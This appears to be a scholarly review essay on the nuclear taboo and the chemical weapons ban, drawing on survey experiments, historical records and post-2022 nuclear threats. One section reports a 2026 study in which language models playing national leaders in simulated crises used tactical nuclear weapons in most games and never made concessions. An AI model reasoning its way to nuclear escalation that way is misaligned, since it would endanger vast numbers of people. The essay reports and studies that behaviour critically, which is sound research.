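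A third school, which includes the political scientists T. V. Paul and Scott Sagan, accepts that there was a norm but thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. Paul calls it a tradition of non-use, based on reputation and precedent. In 1995 he had examined Argentina's attack on the Falklands and the 1973 Arab attack on Israel, where the attackers seem to have counted on their opponents' nuclear restraint. Sagan likewise stresses material interests and the fear of setting a precedent over internalised belief. This view fits Nixon very well, and it fits the Gulf War at least as well as Tannenwald's does, since by then there were 45 years of precedent to protect.

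The theory of precedent fits Korea badly. In 1953 the tradition of non-use was less than eight years old, and Tannenwald found little sign that Eisenhower's officials worried about showing that nuclear weapons were usable. If anything, they wanted to show it. This worry became prominent only in the early 1960s, when more countries seemed likely to acquire the bomb. Precedent also does not easily explain McNamara, who said he thought nuclear use was wrong, or Cohen's listeners, who would not discuss the subject even when the military advantages were presented to them.

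Tannenwald replies to Sagan that a taboo, unlike a tradition, which collapses once somebody breaks it, can survive violations and even grow stronger if others respond with enough horror. The distinction is clear in principle, but no violation has tested it, so nobody knows whether nuclear non-use is a tradition or a taboo. She thinks the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the incest taboo, because any breach would be public and the society of states is small.

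Her account does not easily explain 1953, when a government that could describe the taboo precisely still approved plans to break it. The same is true of NATO's readiness, throughout the Cold War, to use nuclear weapons first. She answers that norms grow by narrowing the circumstances in which an act seems legitimate, and that far fewer circumstances counted as a last resort in 1991 than in 1953. She also claims less than her critics sometimes suppose. She argues that the taboo is necessary to explain the pattern of non-use, but she does not say that it explains most of it.

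That is a fair claim on the evidence from Washington, which supports it best for the years from about 1964 to 1968. There is much less evidence from other capitals. Soviet leaders acted in Afghanistan as though they had no nuclear weapons, but Tannenwald admits that it is hard to know whether they felt a taboo or were simply being careful. For Israel, she relies on the historian Avner Cohen, who argues that its leaders in 1967 and 1973 felt bound by both the growing international norm and their own moral code. Both governments kept their deliberations far more secret than the Americans did, so the history of this supposedly global taboo still relies mostly on records of American deliberations.

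## How strong the nuclear taboo is: experiments, threats and crises

Ordinary opinion polls make the nuclear taboo look strong, at least in the United States. Gelpi and Assaf's *The Trump Taboo Test* cites a poll from March 2004, when the war in Iraq was going badly, in which 60 percent of Americans said their country should use nuclear weapons only in answer to a nuclear attack, 21 percent said it should never use them, and 18 percent would accept using them first. Support for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki has also fallen. At the time, 85 percent of Americans approved of it, but by 2015 only 46 percent called it the right thing to do, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

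Pollsters who ask general questions like these don't say what would be lost by not using nuclear weapons, so people can reject the weapons without giving anything up. Political scientists have therefore begun to describe wars in which restraint would require a large sacrifice, and to randomly vary details of the story between respondents. If two groups then answer differently, the changed detail is the likely reason.

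### Putting a price on restraint

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) set the pattern for this research in *Atomic Aversion*. One of their mock news reports described an American nuclear strike on an Al Qaeda bomb laboratory in Syria that killed 1,000 people. They found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Support for a strike rose dramatically when nuclear weapons were more effective than conventional ones at destroying an important target. People who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because it would set a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

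That reason fits a tradition of non-use better than a taboo. But the evidence on motives is not conclusive, because people who find an act repugnant may still give researchers a practical reason for opposing it.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, went further and recreated the choice the US faced in August 1945. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a news story about a war with Iran. Iran responds to American sanctions by attacking a US warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress declares war. The fighting has already killed more than 10,000 American service members, according to a summary in War on the Rocks, *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. The president can order a ground invasion that will probably kill another 20,000, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. Depending on the version, the bombing is a nuclear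 strike that kills 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that kills 2 million, or a conventional attack that kills 100,000.

About 60 percent approved of the nuclear strike that killed 100,000 people. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told a Harvard audience that almost 60 percent still approved when the strike killed 2 million. The conventional attack had more support than either nuclear strike.

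In the version in which 2 million people die, the strike deliberately kills 100 Iranian civilians for every American soldier it saves. Iran has no nuclear weapons in this scenario, so respondents had no nuclear retaliation to fear. About six in ten accepted the trade. If Americans found nuclear use unthinkable, nearly all of them should have rejected the strike without considering the ratio, much as Tetlock's participants were angry at a hospital administrator merely for weighing a child's life against money.

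The other versions show that the usual objections had little effect. With 100,000 deaths, the ratio is five civilians to one soldier. The larger strike kills twenty times as many people, yet support for it was almost as high. The conventional attack kills as many people as the smaller nuclear strike, so comparing the two isolates the aversion to the weapon itself. More people approved of the conventional attack, which shows that the aversion exists, but it was too weak to bring approval of the nuclear strike below half.

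The Iran story involves weighing lives against other lives, and Tetlock's participants tolerated that kind of choice better. But this does little to show that the taboo would hold in a real war, because any leader tempted to use a nuclear weapon can say that it will save soldiers.

Respondents also weren't simply adding up consequences, because 1.9 million extra deaths would have mattered to anyone who counted all lives equally. Support was higher among Republicans, older people and those who favoured the death penalty for murderers, and it was strongly related to a belief in retribution. Women were as willing as men to use the weapon, and in some scenarios more so. A large majority of the supporters said that the Iranian people bore some responsibility for the strike because they had not overthrown their government. Many supporters apparently did not see the civilians as innocent, which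 would weaken the main argument for sparing them in these supporters' eyes.

### Other publics, and other countries' bombs

Dill, Sagan and Valentino asked similar questions in the United States, Britain, France and Israel in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). According to the political scientist Joshua Schwartz, who reviews this research in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), the American pattern largely held in the other three countries. Majorities or near-majorities would approve of a nuclear strike by their government if it brought military advantages or saved their country's soldiers. All four countries have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not admit it, so their citizens may be more used than most people to the idea that such weapons have a purpose.

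Schwartz ran four experiments of his own in 2021 to test whether people mind a bombing more when a foreign government does it. Three were on Americans and one was on Indians, with between about 650 and 900 people in each. Three adapted the 2013 story about a terrorist laboratory. In these versions, the laboratory belongs to the Islamic State, and the strike has already happened and killed 1,000 civilians. The other experiment adapted the Iran story, with 100,000 civilian deaths. The figures for Russia and Pakistan below come from subtracting the gaps he reports.

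| Respondents | Strike | Approval by country that carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | Nuclear, on terrorist laboratory | United States 53.8%, France 54.3%, Pakistan about 44%, Russia about 40% |
| Americans | Nuclear, on Iranian city | United States 53.7%, Israel 48.9% |
| Indians | Nuclear, on terrorist laboratory | India 55.7%, United States 54.5% |
| Americans (later sample) | Nuclear, on terrorist laboratory | United States 62.9%, Russia about 47% |
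| Americans (later sample) | Conventional, on terrorist laboratory | United States 72.8%, Russia about 49% |

Americans approved of a French nuclear strike as readily as an American one, and Indians made little distinction between American and Indian strikes. Both groups were less willing to accept strikes by rivals, though about two in five Americans still approved of them. Schwartz attributes this pattern to group loyalty, arguing that people excuse violence that protects their side and count allies and partners as part of it.

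The last two rows matter most for the taboo. Americans penalised their own government by about ten points for using a nuclear weapon instead of a conventional one, but penalised Russia by only about two. They disliked the Russian strike mostly because Russia carried it out. If they had objected to the weapon itself, the penalty should not have been smaller when an adversary used it.

About 200 people read each version of most of the stories, so each percentage could easily be seven points too high or too low. Schwartz tests whether approval falls clearly below half and treats his failure to find this as strong evidence against the taboo, but it shows only that the true figure might be half or more. Still, a taboo should push approval far below half, and no figure in the table is close to that low. Schwartz also acknowledges that before collecting the data he had predicted that people would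 judge allies more harshly than their own government, so his explanation of why they don't needs a new test.

Some surveys have found more restraint. Lauren Sukin found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians disapproved of a nuclear attack more than a conventional one in an imagined war with NATO in the Baltics. Schwartz considers these easy tests of the taboo because the enemy in each could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so respondents might have been thinking of their own safety.

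### Approving, preferring and being persuaded

Critics have argued that the stories push people towards the bomb. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery objected that the Iran story offered only a nuclear strike or a costly ground war, when a real president would have other options. In response, Schwartz asked his respondents two more questions. Although 53.7 percent would approve of an American nuclear strike on the Iranian city, only 40.1 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war, and only about a third preferred it to bringing all the troops home without a surrender. About 43 percent thought the strike would be ethical.

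Many people would therefore have chosen something else but would back the president if he ordered a nuclear strike. Schwartz thinks approval is the more important measure, since leaders probably care less about what the public would have chosen beforehand. He may be right about how leaders think, but the gap means that Americans would be more willing to tolerate a nuclear strike than to demand one. A president who wanted to refuse could do so and keep most of the public's support.

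Other researchers have lowered support for nuclear strikes by vividly describing the harm to civilians, reminding people of ethical rules, or telling them that prominent figures were opposed. In every case, support stayed above the level that a taboo implies. Most of these surveys, however, gave respondents a short, tidy news story without the photographs that citizens would see in a real war.

Gelpi and Assaf objected that hypothetical stories have no political stakes, so they used a real case, Donald Trump's first campaign for president. Trump had said he would consider using nuclear weapons against the Islamic State, and had spoken in favour of allies such as Japan acquiring their own. In the week before the 2016 election, they recruited 1,567 American adults, divided equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Each read one of three news stories based on Trump's actual words.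 One story criticised the nuclear deal with Iran, a normal Republican position. Another supported nuclear weapons for allies, and the third supported a nuclear strike on the Islamic State. Half of the participants saw the words attributed to Trump, and half to Paul Evans, an invented Republican candidate for the Senate.

Republicans followed their party on the Iran deal but not on nuclear use. Of those who read the criticism of the deal, 78 percent said it made the world less safe, compared with 63 and 57 percent of those who read the other stories. Among Republicans who read the Iran story, 40 percent supported using nuclear weapons first as a matter of principle, and support was eight points lower among those who read the call for a nuclear strike. Republican support for striking the Islamic State was 44 percent after the Iran story and 43 percent after the call for a strike, and Trump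 was no more persuasive than Evans.

The stories did have one effect on nuclear norms. The share of Republicans who thought it very important to stop the spread of nuclear weapons fell from 77 to 57 percent after they read the case for arming allies. They still supported eliminating nuclear weapons but cared less about the steps towards that goal, which is a way to follow a leader without openly abandoning a norm.

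Gelpi and Assaf conclude that people who hold the norm against first use hold it firmly. Their evidence only partly supports this. By the last week of the campaign, many Republicans must already have heard Trump's views, and those he could persuade may have changed their minds months earlier, in which case one more article would have had little effect. Also, even if one news story doesn't change the minds of people who hold the norm, they can still be a minority in the next war. More than two in five Republicans were already willing to use nuclear weapons against a terrorist group.

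In the two studies of the Islamic State, 31 percent of Gelpi and Assaf's overall sample supported a nuclear strike on the group, while 54 to 63 percent of Schwartz's American respondents approved of one. Gelpi and Assaf asked about a strike that had not happened, and told respondents that some people thought first use was immoral and likely to spread nuclear weapons. Schwartz's respondents read about a completed attack on a laboratory that was making atomic bombs. The samples also differ and were collected years apart, so the comparison is rough. But answers about the same enemy differed by more than twenty points, so no single percentage should be treated as the public's view of nuclear use.

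Defenders of the experiments reply that the taboo should be tested in a hard case. Sagan and his colleagues compare nuclear non-use with the American norm against torture, which seemed secure until the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave officials a reason to break it. This is a good answer to the complaint that the experiments' scenarios favour using the bomb, since the circumstances of a war in which a president seriously considered nuclear weapons would favour it too.

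### Moral judgement among supporters

People who approve of nuclear strikes can still care about morality. In Schwartz's first experiment, 89 percent of those who thought the strike ethical approved of it, compared with 17 percent of those who thought it unethical. He could not tell whether the moral judgment or the approval came first. Some people may have decided to support the strike and then called it ethical to justify themselves.

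Other studies examine people's existing moral beliefs. Schwartz cites Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein's *Greater Goods* (2020) and a 2021 study by Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka of how moral values shape approval of nuclear, chemical and conventional strikes. These and similar studies found more support for nuclear use among people who think violence is right when it protects their own group and punishes those who threaten it. Such people are following a moral rule that favours compatriots over foreigners.

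This helps explain why enemy deaths made so little difference in the Iran experiment. It also makes it harder to strengthen the taboo by appealing to conscience, because some people think the strike is morally right. Persuading them would require showing that the victims are innocent or that the strike would endanger their own side.

### Whether leaders feel it

The public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's main evidence for the taboo concerned presidents and their advisers, and she has since suggested that it is increasingly an elite phenomenon. If she is right, surveys could accurately measure the views of ordinary citizens and still fail to detect the taboo.

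Schwartz has two replies. The first is that leaders pay attention to the public. In an experiment by Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when citizens supported it, because they feared the political consequences of defying the public. This shows that public opinion can influence leaders, but not that a leader with strong scruples would drop them because a poll showed public support.

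His other reply relies on Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 pairs of experiments on elites and the public. Over 98 percent of the effects ran in the same direction in both groups. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the two groups support nuclear use at similar levels. If making a nuclear weapon more effective raised support from 40 to 60 percent among citizens and from 2 to 4 percent among generals, the effects would run in the same direction, but only the generals would have anything like a taboo. Schwartz accepts that only studies of policymakers themselves could settle the matter, and few exist.

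Historical records and war games suggest that many officials expected a terrible reaction abroad to nuclear use, whatever they felt about it themselves. In a 1966 study for the US government, the physicist Freeman Dyson and three colleagues warned that American first use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have an extremely unfavourable effect on allies and might lead Japan to abandon its treaty obligations. Players in a classified American war game gave "world revulsion" as a reason not to use nuclear weapons. Indian policymakers told the political scientist Debak Das that international reactions had worried them greatly during the 1999 Kargil War with Pakistan, the first direct war between two nuclear-armed states.

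Schwartz's results suggest that a leader who holds back for fear of a foreign public's reaction could be wrong, because that public would be fairly forgiving. Restraint would then rest partly on a misperception that officials might correct if they learned about the surveys.

The experiments don't quite establish that. They measured how Americans and Indians, both citizens of nuclear-armed states, would judge a strike by a friendly country against terrorists or, for Americans only, Iran. Dyson's team was worried about Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, and Schwartz surveyed no one there. An ally's government also has to decide whether to keep its bases open and its treaties in force, and a survey answer of "somewhat approve" is a poor guide to that decision.

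### Threats since 2022

Within days of invading Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. That September, with the war going badly for him, he said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that he was not bluffing. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, deterrence does not seem to explain this restraint, but a taboo might.

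Russia may have had several reasons besides the taboo not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Ukraine's main supporters include three nuclear-armed states, and American officials warned of catastrophic consequences if Russia used them. Ukrainian troops were spread along a very long front and offered few targets worth a nuclear warhead. Putin also needed to keep trading with China and India. Any one of these reasons could have been enough, and without records of what his advisers told him, nobody can say how much a sense of taboo contributed.

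The reaction of other governments is easier to interpret. In November 2022, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, declared at their summit in Bali that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was inadmissible. Russia accepted this wording, as did China and India, which had refused to join Western sanctions on Russia. Even governments that wanted to stay on good terms with Moscow publicly rejected what it had threatened.

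The wording required very little of them, however. It set no penalty for violations, and the United States, Britain and France accepted it while relying on nuclear threats for their own defence. Ruling out nuclear threats would also rule out deterrence, which none of those governments considers inadmissible. The statement is better evidence that leaders think they must speak against nuclear use than that they would act against it.

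Threats also affect the taboo in a way that is hard to measure. Putin's threats were frightening because people regard nuclear weapons as uniquely terrible, so he was exploiting the stigma and perhaps also weakening it. Schwartz finds in his surveys that public opposition to nuclear use is weak, so he thinks leaders should be more reluctant to make threats or abandon arms control agreements. If the opposition were firm, he argues, leaders could make threats with less danger that anyone would carry them out.

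In 2026, President Trump threatened Iranian civilisation and later said that nobody should be allowed to use a nuclear weapon. Taken literally, these statements are compatible, since a country with a large air force can destroy a great deal without nuclear weapons. A president can uphold the norm against nuclear weapons, at least in words, while threatening the people it is meant to protect. Sagan and Valentino's respondents also distinguished this norm from the one protecting civilians. More of them approved of killing 100,000 Iranians with conventional bombs than with a nuclear one.

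### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested for the taboo in three large language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of fictional nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to full nuclear war, and were described to the models in words, without numbers. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the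 side that had made the move.

Payne reports that 95 percent of the games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Claude reached that level in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. These figures may slightly overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons, because accidents happened in most games and Payne's count of full nuclear wars includes two that began by accident. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in every game where the scenario set a deadline, but in only 17 percent of the others.

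Full nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower, though still extreme, option, and the accident rule escalated it to full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

In their written reasoning, all three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind from other steps. That line could have served as one of Schelling's focal points, but both sides usually crossed it. Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear use as a way to apply pressure. GPT-5.2 tried to confine its strikes to military targets, but none of the three expressed horror. The models mostly observed a limit between tactical use and total destruction, which is much further up the escalation ladder than the line governments have kept since 1945.

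Payne calls these rates remarkably high by historical standards, but history is a poor comparison because the games had winners and losers, some had deadlines, and in some a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games, so nobody knows how often humans would have used the weapons. However, Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by how the scenario was framed, which is a reason not to treat them as substitutes for human leaders.

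He offers two main explanations for why language models lack the taboo. One is that the taboo depends on fear, which people feel when they picture Hiroshima and language models do not. The other is that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, and every crisis between great powers in that time ended without their use, perhaps because none put leaders under enough pressure to break the taboo.

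The second possibility is real, but the games provide no evidence for it, because the models could have behaved the same way whether the human taboo was robust or about to collapse. The first is more plausible, though the games don't test it either. Payne also mentions the models' training text, which includes a large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The text must also have contained a great deal about the horror of nuclear war, but that did not stop the models. A system can evidently learn what people say about the taboo without being restrained by it, which matters to any government that plans to use such a system for advice in a crisis.

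## Chemical weapons: a ban that was broken, renewed and broken again

Armies have used chemical weapons many times since governments first prohibited them. The prohibition has survived several violations, so it offers some evidence of how governments treat a rule after somebody breaks it. Nobody knows whether the nuclear taboo would survive a violation.

The political scientist Richard Price wrote the main account of how this prohibition formed. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) borrows a method from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault, who traced moral rules back to accidents and power struggles. His 1997 book, *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, applies this method to cases from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. Price argues that nothing about gas made its prohibition inevitable, and that gas could easily have become an ordinary weapon at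 several points.

### A promise about a weapon nobody had

People condemned the use of poison in war long before chemical shells existed. The historian Christopher Capozzola told MIT News (2013) that people in ancient times thought it a treacherous and dishonourable way to fight. During the Crimean War of the 1850s, the British rejected a suggestion to use choking smoke from ships because they thought no honourable combatant could use it. The delegates who wrote down the laws of land war at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899 prohibited poison and poisoned weapons with hardly any discussion.

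According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, Russia had called the conference because it was mainly agrarian and feared what industry would do to armaments. The delegates failed to limit armaments, but they adopted a separate declaration against projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army had such projectiles yet. In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), a chapter comparing gas with nuclear weapons, Price and Tannenwald argue that most delegates agreed because they didn't think the declaration mattered much.

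The ban was also narrow, binding its parties only in wars with one another and lapsing as soon as a country outside the agreement joined the fighting. The United States rejected it, but one American delegate reported a tendency at the conference to "attach odium" to the American position. Price takes this as a first sign of a norm.

### How mass use led to a wider ban

In April 1915 German troops at Ypres, in Belgium, opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. They fired no projectiles, which kept them within the wording of the 1899 ban. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to bits with artillery. The other major powers soon used gas as well.

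The declaration may have slowed them slightly. France at first barred its army from firing shells containing phosgene or prussic acid, two particularly toxic agents. It allowed phosgene in February 1916, when the situation at Verdun looked critical, and fired prussic acid on the Somme that July. In 1919 the director of the French chemical services said France had held these shells back until Germany used equally toxic ones. He had an obvious interest in blaming Germany, and Price advises caution with such postwar accounts.

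Soldiers disagreed about whether gas was the worst thing in the trenches. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, contrasts Wilfred Owen's poem about a man choking on gas with *All Quiet on the Western Front*, in which gas is one misery among many and tanks frighten the soldiers more. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart suffered a gas attack and later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called it one of the most humane weapons. Fritz Haber, the chemist who had led Germany's gas programme, said on receiving the Nobel Prize for chemistry that no army could ignore gas in a future war (NDU Press, 2020).

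Gas might therefore have become generally accepted, as the crossbow and the submarine did. Price and Tannenwald think its own promoters helped prevent this. After the war, chemical manufacturers in the United States and Britain exaggerated what gas could do because they wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' chemical warfare departments did the same because they feared being abolished. In March 1921 the *New York Times*, drawing on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, reported in a front-page headline that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. People who wanted to ban gas were making equally frightening claims, so hardly anyone corrected the exaggerations. In fact, soldiers could protect themselves against gas better than against any other recent offensive weapon.

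The publicity backfired, because frightened citizens wanted governments to ban gas rather than invest in it. By 1926 members of the Chemical Warfare Service were playing down the danger, and the president of the American Chemical Society was blaming public feeling on hysteria and propaganda.

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended that governments treat gas like any other weapon and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, overrode the experts and proposed banning gas altogether. He would have settled for less if other delegations had objected strongly, but they went along with him. They thought he was only repeating earlier bans: the 1899 declaration, which had just failed in the First World War, and a clause that the victors had imposed on Germany at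 Versailles. They also knew that armies could go on preparing for gas warfare.

The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol banned the use in war of germ weapons and of all poisonous gases, however an army released them. Countries could still make and store gas. Most of those that joined reserved the right to use it against anyone who broke the protocol, so in practice they had promised only not to use it first.

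The US Senate refused to ratify even this protocol. Senator David Reed complained that when American troops fought "the next savage race," the protocol would force them to use bayonets and shrapnel instead of gas that blinded people for an hour or so. The United States did not join until 1975.

### Chance, poison and the properties of gas

Each of these agreements gained support because it seemed to add nothing new. Price and Tannenwald conclude that without the nearly empty promise of 1899, governments would probably not have agreed on the bans of the 1920s. Price means accidents like this when he says that chance created the taboo.

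He rejects the usual explanations, which start from the weapon itself. The first is that states banned gas because it was useless, but American officials supported the ban in the 1920s while recognising that their country would lose a material advantage, and military assessments of gas have conflicted ever since. The second is that gas is uniquely cruel, which many of the soldiers who faced it denied. The third, from the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum, is that humans have an inborn aversion to gas, but this makes it hard to explain why four years of war led so many soldiers to grudgingly accept it.

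In Price's account, the link with poison mattered because custom and law already included a rule against poison that nobody felt any need to justify. Anyone who classed gas as a poison could invoke that rule. But the delegates of 1899 evidently didn't think it obviously covered gas, or they would hardly have needed a second agreement.

Price goes a little too far in arguing that the properties of gas don't explain the taboo. By his own account, the fear that aircraft would spread gas over cities was central to the ban of 1925. Propagandists had inflated that fear, but it had some basis, because gas drifts and reaches people hiding in cellars. Price also says the fear lasted because there were few civilian gas casualties in the First World War, so people never got used to gas as they later got used to bombing. He is probably right, but his explanation would not apply to a weapon that nobody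 could imagine being used on a city.

The same Hague conference also adopted a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, another technique that armies had barely developed. By 1945 air forces had burned down dozens of cities. Banning a weapon early in its development is clearly not enough to create a taboo, and Price's account does not fully explain why the gas ban grew into one while the balloon ban disappeared. One possible reason is that air forces came to believe bombing could win wars, while few generals ever believed that of gas.

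### Why nobody used gas on the battlefields of Europe

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) systematically compares three forms of warfare that governments had condemned as inhumane between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing of non-military targets, and poison gas. When the Second World War began, the warring states wanted limits on all three. The limits on submarines and bombing soon collapsed, but the one on gas held between Germany and the Western Allies for the whole war. Legal promises cannot fully explain the difference, because in 1936 Germany had also signed a protocol restricting submarine warfare.

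Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation. Britain and Germany exchanged promises not to use gas first, and each knew that the other had it. Adolf Hitler's regime murdered prisoners with gas, so he had no moral objection to it, and Price accepts that he did not use it in battle largely because he feared retaliation. He could have done great damage with it on the Normandy beaches in 1944.

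Price and Tannenwald reply that fear of retaliation did not save cities from bombing. Both sides had bombers and expected to be bombed in return, and they bombed anyway. Yet leaders dreaded gas attacks more than incendiary raids that could kill tens of thousands of people in a night. Price and Tannenwald argue that this was because diplomats had spent forty years marking gas out as a special threshold. On their view, deterrence did work, but partly because a norm had made gas the weapon to fear.

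A different explanation is that armies weren't ready. According to Legro (2000), the German army had no qualms about gas but lacked many of its newest agents in usable form when the war began. It then gave gas a low priority because conventional attacks were succeeding and raw materials were running short. Price and Tannenwald accept that armies were unprepared, but argue that legal and moral opposition was a main reason they had never adopted gas as a standard weapon. Price finds some evidence of this in Germany, where legal restraints were partly responsible for the small allocations to chemical weapons.

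Legro's own explanation is organisational culture, meaning a military's beliefs about the best way to fight. A service that likes a weapon will treat an accident as a provocation and demand escalation, while one that dislikes the weapon will explain the accident away.

The British army disliked gas because in the First World War it had brought civilian chemists and specially privileged companies into the officers' domain and had complicated the battlefield. The traditional regiments looked down on technical specialists, and the artillery officers in charge of gas seemed to care more about their horses than about gas. The Royal Air Force was better suited to delivering gas but wanted to fill its aircraft with explosives and incendiaries. The German army planned to win by fast armoured advances, which gas would have slowed by clogging its supply lines.

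Both sides made an effort to ignore incidents that could have started a gas war. When Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge in 1939 and killed several Germans, the German command correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In late 1940, when Britain received reports that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, the War Office decided not to publicize any such use. In 1942 it had good evidence that Japan was gassing Chinese troops but again stayed silent, partly because India was vulnerable to attack.

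The worst incident occurred in December 1943, when German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The gas spread through the water and over the town. By Legro's account, about 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the gas. The Allies censored the story and let doctors describe the injuries only in general terms. Britain had reacted very differently in August 1940, when German bombs fell on London by mistake. It answered by bombing Berlin, the kind of war the Royal Air Force had always wanted to fight.

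These cover-ups fit Legro's theory well, but a government afraid of retaliation would also want to hide a provocation. His best evidence against fear alone comes from 1944, when the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept that Japan had used gas, although India was by then out of danger. But Germany could still have started a gas war in Europe, so fear may have played some part.

British leaders showed little moral restraint about using gas. Schmidt argues in *Preparing for Poison Warfare* that historians have failed to recognise how close the Allies came to full-scale chemical attacks. In July 1944 Winston Churchill, the prime minister, asked his military advisers to study the use of gas against Germany and told them to leave morality out of it. They advised against it. According to Legro, they did not want to give up any explosive and incendiary bombs to make room for gas.

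### The Pacific: a case where retaliation was unlikely

The war against Japan was a better test of the taboo. Japanese soldiers were fighting to the death from caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, and thousands of Americans died fighting them. Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the Chemical Warfare Service thought gas was the most promising weapon against cave defences. Price and Tannenwald say that Japan could not have retaliated in kind. The Americans used flamethrowers instead. Legro remarks that there seems to be little logic in burning men alive in caves while regarding gas as illegitimate.

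The United States had several reasons to hold back. President Roosevelt strongly opposed gas, both personally and as a matter of policy, and his army was poorly prepared to use it. Retaliation was also a risk, though Price and Tannenwald define it rather narrowly. Japan had already gassed Chinese troops, who had little protection, and could have done so on a larger scale. Until May 1945, an American gas attack in the Pacific would also have given Germany an excuse to start using gas in Europe.

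Most of these restraints had weakened by the summer of 1945. Roosevelt was dead, Harry Truman did not seem to share his aversion, Germany had surrendered, and years of racist propaganda had made many Americans readier to accept gassing the Japanese. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, proposed using gas. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) explains his proposal as a conflict between an international norm against using gas and a national norm that commanders should protect their own men. Once Marshall saw the choice in these terms, he was weighing one sacred value against another, which Tetlock's experiments suggest people find much easier to contemplate.

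The war ended before anyone had to decide whether to use gas, and Price concedes that the United States might have used it if the fighting had lasted another year or two. The Pacific war is therefore good evidence that something besides deterrence delayed the use of gas, but it gives little reason to think the restraint would have lasted.

The fact that chemical weapons had not been used then became a reason to condemn them. In US Senate hearings on Iraq decades later, a speaker observed that even Hitler had not used them in the Second World War. Nobody present knew why he hadn't, but that fact alone persuaded them that such weapons must be especially bad.

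### Victims who could not answer

Nearly every country that has used gas since 1918 has used it on people who could not retaliate. Italy attacked Ethiopia in 1935 and used gas there into 1936, although it had joined the Geneva Protocol. An Italian newspaper had already argued that Ethiopia was not worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia rather than for using gas, but it left out oil and lifted the sanctions within a year.

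Governments were more alert when the possible victims were European. In August 1936, Britain heard that the two sides in the Spanish Civil War might use gas, and it sent diplomats to investigate and warn both sides of grave consequences. It gave no such attention to Japan's gas attacks in China. Price concludes that the taboo began as a rule among self-described civilised nations. That rule made it harder for them to use gas on each other and easier to overlook its use elsewhere.

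Deterrence predicts much the same pattern, since colonised peoples had no gas of their own. The cases that favour Price are those in which a stronger power did not use gas against an enemy that had none. Price and Tannenwald list the Korean War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan among them. American officials included mustard gas in a plan for attacking China in 1953, which weakens the Korean case. In Vietnam the United States used tear gas and defoliants but not lethal agents, and it denied that this was chemical warfare.

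During the war of 1980 to 1988, Iraq attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and with nerve agents, which disable the nervous system and can kill within minutes. In March 1988 it gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of its own citizens. Until the last year of the war, Iraq denied using chemical weapons. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, then defended their use by telling Europeans that they lived on "a civilized continent". Iraqi leaders also claimed to support the general ban and pleaded self-defence. In *Rules of Engagement*, from the radio programme BackStory, Price said that by refusing to admit what they had done, the Iraqis helped confirm that such weapons were aberrant.

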